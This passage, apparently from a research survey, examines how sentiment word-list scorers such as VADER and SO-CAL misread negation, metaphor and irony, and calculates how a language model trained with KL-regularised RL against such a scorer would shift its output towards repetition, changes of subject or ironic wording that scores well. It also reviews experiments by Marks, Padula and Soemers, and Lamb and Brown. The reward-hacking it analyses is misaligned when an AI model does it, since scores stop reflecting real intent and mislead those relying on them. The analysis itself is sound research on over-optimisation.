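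The choice of negation rule makes almost no difference to accuracy on whole reviews. SO-CAL normally shifts a negated word's score by a fixed amount. When Taboada and colleagues reversed the score's sign instead, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%, a difference of about 19 reviews in 5,100.

### Where a negation ends

A scorer also needs a method for identifying which words a negation affects. Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann (2017), in *Understanding Negations in Information Processing*, compared several methods on 5,006 film reviews. Using a list of about 4,200 positive and negative words, they subtracted the number of negative words in each review from the number of positive words and divided the result by the review's length. They then measured how much of the variation in the reviewers' ratings this score explained (R²).

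The score accounted for 8.7% of the variation when negation was ignored. The best fixed rule, reversing the sentiment of the four words after each negation, raised this to 9.6%. A three-word window, which is what VADER uses, gave 9.5%. Reversing the whole sentence gave 6.6%, worse than ignoring negation. So the length of VADER's window probably doesn't cause most of its errors.

Pröllochs and colleagues also trained a program to find the negated words itself, which reached 13.8%. The program went through each review, marking each word as negated or not, and received a reward at the end if the adjusted score was closer to the reviewer's rating than the unadjusted one. This is reinforcement learning, but the target was the human rating and the program could correct the scorer.

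The program may have learned something other than negation, or something in addition to it. It reversed 38% of all the listed words and found about 75 separate negated stretches in an average review, which is more than anyone writes. Three-quarters of these stretches were a single word long. The program based each decision on the word itself and on whether it had just marked the previous word, so it could learn to reverse a word whose listed value is wrong for film reviews, even with no "not" nearby. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from better word values. The program also accounted for more of the variation on the reviews used for training (22.3%) than on new reviews, so some of what it learned didn't carry over.

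The program did not learn to treat "hardly", "barely", "rarely" or "less" as negations. This is only weak support for VADER's treatment of "hardly" as a mild dampener, because the words may have been too rare to learn from, and Pröllochs and colleagues give no counts for them. Taboada and colleagues also remark that "hardly" and "barely" are very difficult to interpret outside a discourse.

Even 13.8% is a small share of the variation. The averaged Twitter word counts that O'Connor and colleagues compared with Gallup's poll accounted for about 53% of the variation in that poll. For a single review, the word count leaves most of the difference between a good rating and a bad one unexplained, however well a program handles "not".

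### Verbs that reverse, and insults that praise

Some verbs, nouns and adjectives can reverse the sentiment of a phrase, as "not" does. Schulder, who calls them polarity shifters in his dissertation on the subject, points out that alleviating pain is good and abandoning hope is bad, although neither phrase contains a negation word. He says that research on negation had dealt almost exclusively with a handful of words like "not", "no" and "without".

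SO-CAL gives a verb like "eliminate" a negative value of its own. Taboada and colleagues expect that adding this value to those of the other words in the sentence will usually have much the same effect as reversing the sentiment. This may work for "eliminated the benefits", where a negative and a positive value roughly cancel. But "eliminated the problems" contains two negative words, so it scores as doubly bad even though it is good news.

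Scorers also have difficulty with negative words that strengthen praise. In the lecture-based survey *Computational evaluation*, Taboada (2025) discusses pairs such as "devastatingly effective", "strangely compelling" and "beautifully heartbreaking", and finds it hard to say what score the whole phrase should get. Most of SO-CAL's adverb dictionary was built automatically by giving each adverb the value of its adjective. If "terribly" inherits the −5 of "terrible" and "good" is worth +3, then "terribly good" scores −2. Listing "terribly" as an intensifier instead would fix "terribly good" and also suit "terribly disappointing", but "terribly written" would lose its only negative score.

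Taboada gives examples of this construction but no error rates. Her group found it extremely common in evaluative text, though how often it makes a score wrong is unknown. The error in "terribly good" also makes praise look worse than it is, so it would help only someone trying to lower a score.

### Metaphor and idiom

Rentoumi, Petrakis and colleagues, in *United we stand*, tested whether word lists do badly on metaphors, as they should if they fail on figurative language as such. They started with 1,000 news headlines that had human polarity labels. They picked out 87 that contained metaphors and another 190 that used a word in an expanded sense, which stretches the literal meaning less than a metaphor does. In "Ancient coin shows Cleopatra was no beauty", for example, "beauty" means a beautiful woman.

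One study compared a lexicon with rules, a trained system and a combination of the two. The rule-based program looks up word polarities and combines them along the grammar of the sentence. For example, it combines "no" and "beauty" into a negative phrase, then passes the negative value up to the whole headline. The trained system first estimates each word's WordNet sense by choosing the one most closely related to the senses of its neighbours. It then assigns a polarity to that sense and passes the sequence to a statistical model trained on labelled headlines. The combination uses the trained system for most headlines and the rules for those where the trained system's confidence is lowest.

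| Headlines | Lexicon and rules | Word senses and trained model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 with metaphors | 64 correct (74%) | 65 correct (75%) | 71 correct (82%) |
| 190 with expanded senses | 129 correct (68%) | 126 correct (66%) | 141 correct (74%) |

(The counts follow from the published shares for positive and negative headlines.) The combination did best, but its lead over the rules alone was not statistically significant on either set, and its rules also had 54 extra modifiers. It did worse when the values for the metaphorical senses were produced automatically, with 66 and 134 headlines correct. Separating the senses of a word, as SentiWordNet does, evidently helps only if the program picks the right sense and that sense has the right value.

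Surprisingly, a lexicon and some grammar got 74% of the metaphors right, which is in the same range as SO-CAL's results on ordinary reviews. This is probably because a metaphor often keeps the polarity of the words it borrows. One of Taboada's examples comes from a newspaper comment about an economic "Tsunami" of ageing baby boomers. The word is negative, and so is the trend it describes, in the writer's view. Similarly, a list that counts "death" as negative gives the right polarity for "I was bored to death" in a film review. The list gives the wrong result when the borrowed word and the message have opposite polarity, as in "a golden cage". Rentoumi and colleagues don't report how many of their 87 headlines were of that kind.

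Multi-word entries add little to SO-CAL's accuracy on whole reviews. Its verb dictionary has 152 of them, mostly phrasal verbs like "fall apart", and the program uses a phrase's score instead of the scores of its individual words, so "funny" scores +2 but "act funny" scores −1. When Taboada and colleagues made the program ignore all such entries, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of idioms missing from the dictionary, because both versions score those incorrectly.

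### Irony and insincere praise

Irony is harder for a word list to score than metaphor, because the writer means roughly the opposite of the listed word. Taboada quotes a comment on a proposal for a national daycare plan in Canada that opens with "Wow, great idea!", suggests planting some money trees, and promises that everything will then be okay. A reader can tell that the writer thinks the plan is unaffordable, but a word list scores the comment as positive because it contains words of praise and no negative words.

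Sarcastic passages sometimes contain a negative word that a scorer can detect. A music site asked reviewers to complete the sentence "This is great music to play while…", and one answered that he played it while getting ready to go out, because hearing "this garbage" made him want to leave. The word "garbage" might lead to a correct score. A car review that praises a small truck for having plenty of leg room "for kids" contains no such word, and recognising the complaint requires knowing that children have short legs.

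SO-CAL ignores sentiment words inside quotation marks because they may not express the writer's own opinion, and this rule happens to filter out a little irony. It also ignores sentiment words in questions, which can discard sincere opinions. One reviewer, for example, used a rhetorical question to ask how an author could get away with marketing "this amateurish crap". To avoid such errors, SO-CAL counts the sentiment word if a word like "this" appears near it.

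In tests on ordinary text, word lists miss a great deal of negative opinion. In the experiment with tweets, with negation ignored, three hand-made lexicons recognised between 59% and 72% of the positive messages but only 35% to 45% of the negative ones, even though all three contain more negative than positive words. Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest that people can express negative sentiment with few or no clearly negative words. Tweets in which a lexicon found no match also count as failures, so these figures don't separate sarcasm from plain understatement or missing vocabulary.

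Polite concessions also put positive words in negative texts. When Taboada and a colleague examined reviews that word counting had got wrong, they found that the writers often mentioned good points only to dismiss them. "Although the ending was a happy one, it was also a little sad" contains one positive word and one negative word, but it emphasises the sadness. A reviewer may also spend several sentences on how nice a film looks before complaining about what it cost. This praise is literal and probably sincere, but it still skews the count.

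Taboada's survey still describes irony and sarcasm as a very difficult problem for sentiment analysis in general, including learned systems. It mentions work on how well large language models take account of context but reports no test comparing such a model with a word list on the same ironic texts.

### Lists that only count

A list that gives every entry the same number of points is effectively a keyword scorer, because its total is a count. Taboada and colleagues tested two such lists on their reviews without context rules. The General Inquirer, a hand-made 1960s list of a few thousand words, classified 64.2% of the reviews correctly. The Maryland dictionary, generated from a thesaurus, has 76,775 words and phrases but classified only 58.2% correctly.

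The longer list did worse because it matched too much. It counted "plot" as negative, presumably because the word can also mean a conspiracy, and so penalised reviews for mentioning a film's plot. It counted the noun "novel" as positive, and also scored "book", "cotton", "here" and "year" as positive or negative. Choosing words more carefully doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Taboada and colleagues collected 228 sentiment words from 50 film reviews that were missing from their own dictionaries, and added them. Accuracy on the film reviews fell by 4%. They think rarer words tend to describe what happens in a film and are weak evidence of whether it is any good.

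Filters for abusive language face the same trade-off. Many of the abusive comments in Taboada's survey contain no word that would be sensible to put on a filter's list. One calls a politician "piglet" and describes him squealing on his hind legs. Others use the hashtag #HeaveSteve, which likens a prime minister to vomit. The filter could list "piglet" and "heave", but it would then also flag harmless stories about farms and rough sea crossings.

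How much that matters depends on how rare abuse is. Suppose that 1% of comments are abusive, and that a filter catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 comments it flags 60 abusive ones and 198 innocent ones, so more than three-quarters of what it blocks is harmless, even though it judges nearly 98% of all comments correctly. (The numbers are invented, but any filter for something rare faces the same arithmetic.)

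### Why average accuracy doesn't carry over to optimised text

These reviews, tweets and headlines were written for readers, and accuracy on them weights each construction by how often people use it. Suppose that one review in a thousand uses "wonderful" sarcastically and that a scorer gets every one of them wrong. Among SO-CAL's 5,100 reviews, that would be about five mistakes, which would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a model optimised against the scorer could use the same construction in every text it wrote.

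There is some evidence that very high scores are more reliable than middling ones in ordinary language. When Kiritchenko and colleagues compared their automatic word list with three hand-made ones, the lists agreed on the polarity of 74% to 78% of shared words, but on about 99% of those with the most extreme values. Something similar is probably true of whole texts, because a person who uses many words of praise generally means them. But if a training process has produced the text because it scores well, those words are no longer evidence that anybody is pleased.

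The tests therefore put no upper limit on the error rate for optimised text. Measuring that rate requires optimising a model against the scorer and having people read its output.

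## What the formulas predict when a model is optimised against them

We can partly predict what a model will write from its training objective, without running an experiment. If training with a KL penalty worked perfectly, the resulting policy would follow the formula from the first section, which reweights every text by its reward. We could then use the word values and the original model's probabilities to calculate how much more common a particular text would become.

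### From the penalty to the odds

For a fixed prompt and a possible continuation *y*, the formula is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

As before, π\* is the ideal policy, π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward and β is the penalty for drifting from π₀. ∝ means "proportional to", which lets us omit the constant *Z*.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines of calculus. At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one continuation to another cannot improve the objective, so the quantity *r*(*y*) − β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every continuation. Solving for π\*(*y*) gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same expression to control theory and to statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution,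 and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. β corresponds to temperature in physics, and when it is high, differences in reward have little effect on the distribution.

For two continuations *a* and *b*, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. The constant *Z* cancels, which avoids an infeasible sum over all possible continuations.

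This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which prior odds are multiplied by the strength of the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the reward term a "pseudo-likelihood". With a word list, the reward term differs from a real likelihood because it is the same wherever a word such as "great" appears. A real likelihood would reflect how strongly the word suggests that the writer is pleased, given everything else in the sentence.

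### What one more "great" is worth

Marks and colleagues used a reward simple enough to calculate by hand. They added up the VADER values of all the words in the prompt and continuation, divided the sum by 5 and limited the result to between −10 and 10. Their KL coefficient, β, was 0.5. They used VADER's lexicon without its rules for negation and emphasis. The GDELT Project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* describes the same simplification in a system for analysing news.

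*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) gives "great" a value of 3.1, the average rating from ten people who judged the word out of context. One more "great" adds 3.1/5 = 0.62 to the reward and multiplies the odds of a continuation by e^(0.62/0.5), or about 3.5. For a word with value *v*, the factor is e^(0.4*v*), which is 2.1 for "good" (1.9), 1.4 for "okay" (0.9) and 0.37 for "horrible" (−2.5).

Putting "not" in front of "great" doesn't change the reward, so ideal training doesn't change the odds of "The soup was great" relative to "The soup was not great". Unless the total reaches the limit, counting listed words in the prompt doesn't affect training either, because they add the same amount to every continuation's score.

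Sixteen "great"s score 9.92, and a seventeenth reaches the limit of 10. Marks and colleagues introduced the limit because training collapsed without one. The limit does little to discourage repetition in a short text, since the odds against a neutral text have risen by a factor of about 400 million by the sixteenth "great".

Padula and Soemers instead rewarded their models with VADER's normalised score, which flattens out quickly. The table compares the two rewards, both with β = 0.5, for a text whose only listed word is "great".

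| Number of "great"s | Summed reward | Factor on the odds against a neutral text | VADER's normalised score | Factor on the odds against a neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 12 | 0.85 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.10 | 493 | 0.97 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 9.92 | 413 million | 0.997 | 7.3 |

The two start level by coincidence. A sixth "great" would multiply the odds by another 3.5 under the summed reward, but by only 1.02 under the normalised score. Both rewards encourage the model to include a "great", but only the summed reward rises by the same amount with each additional one.

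Lowering β magnifies all these factors. This is one way to cause what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimisation, where the outputs satisfy the checker but not the purpose of the training.

### Four continuations of one prompt

Suppose that the prompt is the first sentence of a restaurant review, "We ordered the soup," and that "great" is the only listed word in any of the table's four continuations. The original shares are invented to illustrate the formula, and they ignore everything else the model could write.

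| Continuation | Summed reward | Original share | Ideal share with summed reward | Ideal share with normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal and intended: "It was great." | 0.62 | 70% | 61.3% | 69.9% |
| Repetitive: "Great great great great great." | 3.10 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Idiomatic: "It needed a great deal of salt." | 0.62 | 20% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Ironic: "Great, cold soup." | 0.62 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 9.9% |

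Each value in the summed-reward column is the original share multiplied by e^(reward/0.5), then divided by the total of these products. The multiplier is 3.5 for the sentences with one "great" and 493 for the repetitive one.

Irony and idiom become slightly less common here, because repetition takes share from the other three texts in proportion to their size. Sincere praise is about seven times as common as irony both before and after training, because the scorer can't tell them apart and gives both the same score. If a scorer's failure to detect irony were enough to produce ironic text, irony should have gained on sincere praise.

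### When non-literal text should win

The result changes if sincere praise was unlikely to begin with. Suppose the prompt is "The soup arrived cold, after fifty minutes." Most continuations will be complaints, and the model can raise its score either by dropping the complaint or by complaining in words that the list counts as positive. The next table again uses invented original shares and β = 0.5. It leaves out repetition, as if another rule had made it worthless. The last column applies VADER's negation rules as well as its normalisation.

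| Continuation | Original share | Ideal share with summed reward | Ideal share with full VADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was horrible." | 60% | 14% | 31% |
| "It was not great." | 30% | 65% | 16% |
| "Great, cold soup." | 6% | 13% | 32% |
| "It also needed a great deal of salt." | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| "It was great." | 1% | 2% | 5% |

With the summed reward, every sentence that contains "great" becomes about 2.2 times as common. Sincere praise grows by the same factor as irony, but it starts from 1% and so remains rare. The largest absolute increase is in "It was not great", an ordinary literal complaint with a modifier. A model trained this way would appear to have learned to exploit the scorer's failure to handle negation. In a sense it would have, but only because people already complain in those words.

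Full VADER gives "It was not great" a score of −0.51, so that sentence loses its advantage. The ironic sentence still scores 0.62, and its share rises to more than twice what it was with the cruder scorer. This makes it the most common of the five, narrowly ahead of "It was horrible." Fixing how the scorer handles "not" has shifted the optimisation pressure to constructions it still misreads. These also include "It was hardly great", which would score 0.59 because VADER treats "hardly" as a mild dampener. People write sentences like that without being especially figurative.

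The formula favours none of the texts that share a score, but among texts that share a meaning, it favours those whose words score well. When that meaning is a complaint, many of the favoured texts are negated, idiomatic or ironic. For example, "Great, cold soup" and "It was horrible" express much the same opinion, but their summed rewards differ by 1.12, which multiplies the odds of the ironic text over the plain one by 9.4.

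The prompt is one thing that can hold the meaning roughly fixed. A second objective is another. Suppose that the task is to summarise a customer's complaint, and that a separate checker deducts one point if the summary misreports the customer's opinion. "The customer thought the soup was great" loses a point and "The customer waited a great deal longer than expected" does not. With β = 0.5, that deduction multiplies the odds in favour of the idiom by e², or about 7.4. For non-literal text to win in this way, three things have to be true:

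- The prompt or a second objective makes the literal use of the listed word unlikely or costly.
- The original model gives a reasonable probability to a fluent idiom, metaphor or modifier that contains the word.
- The scorer gives the word about the same value in that construction as in its literal use.

Figurative language can also gain by avoiding listed words. "The soup belonged down the drain" scores 0 if none of its words is on the list, while "The soup was horrible" scores −2.5 before division. This difference multiplies the metaphor's probability relative to the plain insult by 2.7. But a literal sentence like "I left most of it in the bowl" gains just as much, so a penalty on negative words encourages understatement and factual complaint as well as metaphor.

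### When repetition or a change of subject should win

Under the summed reward, repetition can make a text likely even if the original model rarely produced it. A line of ten "great"s would become more likely than the sincere sentence in the first example if the line's original share were above about 0.001%. Adding another "great" makes a text at least as likely as before if the original model gives the longer text at least 29% of the probability of the shorter one, because 0.29 × 3.5 is about 1.

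A review that calls the food, the wine, the view, the staff and the music great, in five proper sentences, scores the same as "Great great great great great", but the original model is probably much more likely to write the review. So if there is no limit on length, the formula predicts fluent, lavish praise before gibberish.

This changes if a continuation may have only twenty words. Twenty "great"s reach the score limit of 10, while a fluent passage with four "great"s earns 2.48. The difference multiplies the odds in favour of repetition by about 3.4 million. Whether that is enough depends on the original model. The first few repetitions are very unlikely in ordinary prose, but language models tend to assign a high probability to continuing a loop once it has started, so the later ones may lower the passage's probability only slightly. VADER's normalised score would give the twenty "great"s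 almost no advantage, since four already score 0.95.

Changing the subject is an effective way to raise the reward when it alters many listed words at once and nothing in the objective requires the model to stay on topic. In the earlier warehouse fire summary, suppose a passage about the damage has word values totalling −5 and one about the grateful neighbours totals +8. The summed rewards differ by 2.6, which multiplies the odds in favour of the neighbours by e^5.2, or about 181. If the original model was 50 times as likely to write about the damage as the neighbours, the ideal policy would be 3.6 times as likely to write about the neighbours as the damage. VADER's normalised score would multiply the odds by only about 29, so the damage would remain the more likely subject.

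A single idiom usually adds one listed word, whereas a cheerful subject can add a dozen. So without a topic check, changing the subject looks like a better strategy than irony under the summed reward, and the resulting text is fluent, literal and not false. A topic check removes this easier alternative, which makes the conditions for non-literal text more likely to be met.

### Equal scores, equal treatment

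If a metaphor and a literal sentence have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and training leaves their relative odds unchanged. A word-list scorer's inability to recognise metaphors therefore explains why it doesn't discourage them, but doesn't support the claim that it encourages them. Any preference for metaphors has to come from the original model's probabilities or from another constraint.

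The formulas' prediction is clearest for keyword scorers, because many of them give only two rewards. VADER would do the same if someone turned it into a yes-or-no reward. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as a typical threshold for calling a sentence positive, and a single "great" passes it, so a second one would earn nothing more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when texts can only pass or fail, the ideal policy approaches the original model restricted to texts that pass as β approaches zero, with the relative probabilities of those texts unchanged. Drawing texts from the original model and discarding the failures would give the same mixture without any training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* lists this method among the simplest alternatives to training.

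Suppose that 1% of a model's forest stories contain the word "copper", 0.9% as a colour and 0.1% as a metal. A reward of 1 for the word, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of including it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 99.6% of stories would then contain it. The colour would still account for nine in ten uses of the word, as it did before training. But stories that use it as a colour would go from 0.9% to about 90% of all stories, and this hundredfold increase could easily be mistaken for a learned preference for using the word as a modifier.

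A researcher could test this by collecting texts with the same score from the original and trained models, one prompt at a time, and having people count how many use the listed words non-literally. If the shares match, the formula explains the result. A higher share in the trained model would point to another constraint, or to a policy that isn't close to the ideal one. The prompts must be kept separate because training can raise the number of high-scoring texts more for some prompts than for others, which would change the overall share even if the share within each prompt stayed the same.

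Real policies may well be unable to represent the ideal mixture exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to push them towards a handful of passing texts. His toy example has five possible texts, three of which pass, and the ideal mixture gives those three 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect policy stays close to these proportions but writes a failing text 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time but writes the same text 88% of the time. On his numbers, the second policy scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

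A collapsed policy could write sarcasm in nearly every review even though sincere praise received the same reward, and the formula for the ideal policy can't predict this. Repeating the run with different random seeds would help explain it. If the cause was an accident of sampling, the result might not recur, but a policy might also collapse every time onto whatever the original model wrote most often.

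## Experiments that reward text for its sentiment-lexicon score

The calculations so far describe a fully optimised policy. A real training run samples a limited number of texts, changes the model in small steps and stops at some point, so the only way to find out what the trained model writes is to read its output.

### Summed word values

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained three open language models on the last section's summed reward, kept between −10 and 10. Their paper, *Beyond Training Objectives*, is another version of the one that supplied that reward. The models, Pythia 70M, Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M, were tiny even for 2023, with between 70 and 160 million parameters. Each model received the opening of an IMDb film review and wrote a continuation. The training used Proximal Policy Optimization with batches of 64 texts.

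The KL coefficient was 0.5, the value of β in the last section's tables, but this may be only its starting value. Marks and colleagues used the software library TRL and left every setting they don't list at its default. Padula and Soemers, who also used TRL, describe its version of the algorithm as having an adaptive penalty. Such a penalty grows when the policy drifts further than intended and shrinks when it drifts less. If β changed this way during training, the odds in those tables are only a rough guide to these runs.

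The task gave the models little reason to write figuratively. Praise is unlikely to follow an opening like "I walked out after twenty minutes", but the reward does not penalise a reviewer who suddenly changes his mind or moves on to a different film that he loved. Testing whether optimisation favours irony or idiom would require openings that firmly commit the reviewer to a complaint.

Training collapsed when the reward had no upper or lower limit, but the paper doesn't describe what the collapse looked like. A collapsed policy may repeat one phrase endlessly, as one would expect from a summed reward. But a few enormous rewards can also cause enormous updates that make training unstable, and the text then degenerates for reasons that have little to do with the word list.

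The limits are weak evidence. They only matter if some texts would otherwise have scored above 10 or below −10. With the division by 5, a text needs seventeen "great"s to score above 10. Few continuations of a film review contain that much praise, so if high scores caused the collapse, the models had probably started to write either extremely dense praise or repetition. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the runs without limits also divided the sum by 5. If they didn't, four "great"s were enough, and plenty of sincere reviews would have scored above 10.

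Marks and colleagues were mainly interested in what the reward had changed inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a model's internal activity in terms of a few active features at a time. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts reward from those features, and used it to reconstruct a value for individual words. They list thirty words for GPT-Neo 125M, including these:

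| Word | VADER value | Value reconstructed from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| won | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| interesting | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| good | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| masterpiece | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| wonderful | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| lost | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| reluctantly | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| terrible | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| boring | −1.3 | −2.8 |

The reconstructed value has the right sign for 28 of the 30 words, all except "lost" and "reluctantly". But it is a poor guide to strength. Among the 16 positive words, its correlation with the published values is only about 0.02.

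Marks and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, to test whether the method ranks negative words correctly. Tau was 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10 for the three models. The paper calls two of these correlations significant, but their p-values of about 0.08 are above the usual threshold of 0.05. A tau of 0.10 means the method put roughly 55% of word pairs in the right order.

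If the reconstruction is faithful, these models learned which words earn a reward, but only roughly how much each one earns. Such a model would probably choose between "masterpiece" and "good" by which fits more easily, rather than by which earns more. But the regression may have missed something the models learned. And a positive value for "wonderful" in a model's internals doesn't show whether the model uses the word sincerely.

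A different version of the paper used GPT-4 to describe the features in words, then added up the absolute sentiment values in the descriptions. After training, the total rose from 58.1 to 90.9 for Pythia 70M, from 43.4 to 68.1 for Pythia 160M and from 58.5 to 80.6 for Pythia 410M. This total is itself a word-list score, applied to GPT-4's prose. One published description, of a feature "looking for negative sentiments or criticisms", contains negative words only because it names what the feature responds to. According to the paper, the measure is only a proxy for how well a model has learned the reward.

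None of this involved reading what the trained models wrote. The paper and its appendices contain no continuations from them, apart from a diagram of the training process in which a model finishes a prompt with "just fine". Marks and colleagues promised to publish the trained weights. Anyone with the weights could generate a few hundred continuations and read the ones that contain words from the lexicon.

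### VADER's full score

Padula and Soemers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could teach language models to do arithmetic and design board games, using rewards calculated by ordinary programs. They first repeated a known exercise to check that their software worked. The exercise takes a version of GPT-2 with extra training on film reviews and rewards it for completing reviews positively. The original reward came from DistilBERT, a small neural network that others had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Padula and Soemers ran the exercise with this reward and again with VADER's normalised score.

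With either reward, GPT-2 and Pythia 410M steadily improved, while the much larger code model Llama Code 13B made no significant gains. The large model could write sensible reviews when asked, and Padula and Soemers suspect a technical incompatibility between the training library, the Llama design and the reduced numerical precision they used to fit the model into memory. The two smaller models ran at normal precision, so the result doesn't show that larger models are harder to push towards a word list.

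Because VADER's normalised score flattens out, it mostly rewards turning negative texts positive. Replacing a review whose word values total −8 with one that totals +8 raises the normalised score from −0.90 to 0.90. Doubling the total to +16 adds only another 0.07. Under the summed reward, the same two changes add 3.2 and 1.6.

The context rules also create an easy way to outweigh a negative opening, if the program scores the opening along with the continuation. "The script was terrible and the music was great" has a total of 1.0 and a score of 0.25. Replacing "and" with "but" raises the score to 0.68, because VADER then halves the −2.1 for "terrible" and multiplies the 3.1 for "great" by 1.5. The new sentence is literal, fluent English, and a reader would agree that "but" shifts the emphasis to the music, but the reviewer's opinion of the film has barely changed. With the trained model,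 one could check in a few minutes whether GPT-2 learned to write "but" more often by counting the word in its output.

According to the paper's conclusion, training encouraged the model to write "exclusively positive reviews". The evidence is the reward curves, and the VADER curves show only that VADER's scores rose. The runs with DistilBERT behaved similarly, which is mildly reassuring, but each curve shows a model's progress on its own reward. Scoring the VADER-trained model's reviews with DistilBERT would have been more informative. If DistilBERT's ratings had not risen along with VADER's, something other than sincere praise had probably raised VADER's scores.

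Simple counts would narrow down the explanation further. If the model had learned to repeat itself, the number of different listed words would fall relative to the total number. If it had learned to change the subject, the continuations would share fewer names and nouns with their openings. These counts would not detect irony or idiom, so a person has to read the reviews and mark how each listed word is used. Padula and Soemers did not need these checks because they were testing their software, but without them, a rising score in their experiment is compatible with repetition, a change of subject, and irony or idiom, as well as with success.

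They also tried training without the KL penalty. The reward rose faster and ended higher, but they say they can't rule out that style or grammar got worse as a result. The run used DistilBERT as its reward, so this result isn't evidence about word lists. VADER's formulas suggest that removing the penalty would matter more for the summed values than for the normalised score, but neither experiment tested this.

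### Poems that a program edits for emotion

*TwitSong 3.0*, an older paper by Lamb and Brown, does include sample texts and readers' opinions of them. It describes a program that makes rhyming four-line poems out of news articles. The program collects short phrases from the articles, generates more with a Markov chain (a simple model that picks each word based on the previous few), and then repeatedly edits the lines to raise their scores, without changing any model's weights.

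Each line gets four scores, which the program puts on a common scale and adds together:

- Emotion is the sum of the line's word values for one chosen emotion, such as joy or disgust, in the NRC Hashtag Emotion Lexicon, a list made for short texts like tweets.
- Imagery is another sum over a word list, this time one that separates concrete words from abstract ones.
- Metre measures how closely the line alternates unstressed and stressed syllables, as in "Amazing Grace".
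- Topicality rewards three-word sequences that are common in the articles, with a bonus for words that are typical of the topic.

The program finds the criterion on which a line does worst, and any others below a set threshold, and looks for the word that contributes least to it. It then generates twenty new endings for the line from that point. It keeps the best lines for the next round and stops when the average score of the top ten no longer rises, usually within 15 to 20 rounds. In a poem about the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, where the target emotion was surprise, the program flagged every word of "thanos to grow the universe" because none had much to do with surprise and some were missing from the lexicon.

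An early prototype replaced one word at a time instead of rewriting the rest of the line. Given a politician's remarks from presidential debates, it produced lines like "let wall wall wall wall wall wall street". The paper attributes this repetition to the method of editing. The emotion lexicon is an unlikely cause, but the topicality score may well have been responsible, since "Wall Street" must have been a frequent phrase in the source. To limit repetition, the finished program discards lines that begin or end with the same word as the best line in their rhyming group, and it lets the programmer name words that may appear only once in a group. Lines also have a fixed length of six or eight syllables, so the program can't raise a line's summed score by making it longer.

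To test whether the editing helped, Lamb and Brown made three poems on each of 30 topics. The program edited one towards high scores and another towards low scores. It edited the third only as much as it needed to get four rhyming lines, and chose those lines without regard to their scores. Readers chose between two of the three poems on six questions, including which they preferred and which better expressed the target emotion. The 81 participants included 32 published poets, but only 46 people finished the long survey.

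| Comparison | Published poets | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Edited for high scores or barely edited | Chose high scores on all six questions | Chose high scores on all six questions |
| Edited for low scores or barely edited | No significant difference | Chose low scores on all six questions |
| Edited for high scores or for low scores | No significant difference | No significant difference |

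Readers noticed the editing, but those who weren't published poets thought that even poems the program had edited *away* from an emotion expressed it better than the barely edited ones. Neither they nor the published poets could reliably tell high-scoring poems from low-scoring ones, although this comparison should have shown the largest difference if the scores measured what they were supposed to.

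Lamb and Brown suspect that metre explains much of this. A line that alternates unstressed and stressed syllables has a regular beat, and so does its opposite, which alternates stressed and unstressed ones. Editing for a low metre score would therefore still produce poems with a better rhythm, and readers who liked the rhythm may have favoured those poems on the other questions too. The survey had no question about metre, so this is a guess. It also had no "neither" option, which several respondents would have liked.

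The published poets chose the high-scoring poems slightly more often than the low-scoring ones on all six questions. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 64. That figure treats the questions as six independent coin tosses, but the correlations among preference, creativity, novelty and imagery were all above 0.8. Someone who preferred one poem for any reason would tend to choose it on most of the questions, so the true probability is higher.

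Several readers commented that the poems didn't convey the intended emotions very well, and the poets complained of incoherence and "word salad". One Olympic poem that was meant to express joy ends "swiss stones for pavel is absurd / swiss stones for him and there". Lines like these are hard to classify as literal or figurative because the words have no intended sense to depart from. Any emotional words in them have no sentence around them to give them force, so the lines resemble "great great wonderful great" more than sarcasm.

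A Markov chain is also unlikely to produce sarcasm, because one trained on a handful of news stories will seldom write a fluent sarcastic line for the editing to keep. The same concern applies, less strongly, to the models of 70 to 410 million parameters in the VADER experiments. A modern model can write a sarcastic complaint on request, so if these older systems failed to write one, that would be weak evidence about what a modern model would learn from the same reward.

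Lamb and Brown adopted the imagery score because earlier researchers had found more concrete words in successful poems than in unsuccessful ones, and one study had found concrete imagery to be among the best predictors of whether a poet was a professional. People had written those poems without regard to the score's word list. When the program edited lines to contain more of the listed words, readers did not find the imagery significantly better than in poems it had edited to contain fewer.

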